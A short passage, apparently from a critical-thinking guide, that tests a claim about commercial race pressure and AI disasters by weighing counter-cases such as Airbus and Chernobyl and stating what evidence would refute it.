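3. **Look for counter-cases.** The Airbus aircraft that Boeing was racing against entered service without comparable crashes, so competition does not always lead to disaster. Chernobyl was a state project with no customers to win, so disasters also happen without it.
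4. **State what would refute it.** The claim would be wrong if developers under strong commercial pressure tested their models as thoroughly as those under little pressure, or if longer testing rarely found anything serious.

Wooldridge's quotation gives a good reason to ask AI companies what they tested before a release and what they did not test. It does not support the prediction that a disaster would end interest in AI, because that depends on how people respond and whether they have an alternative to AI.
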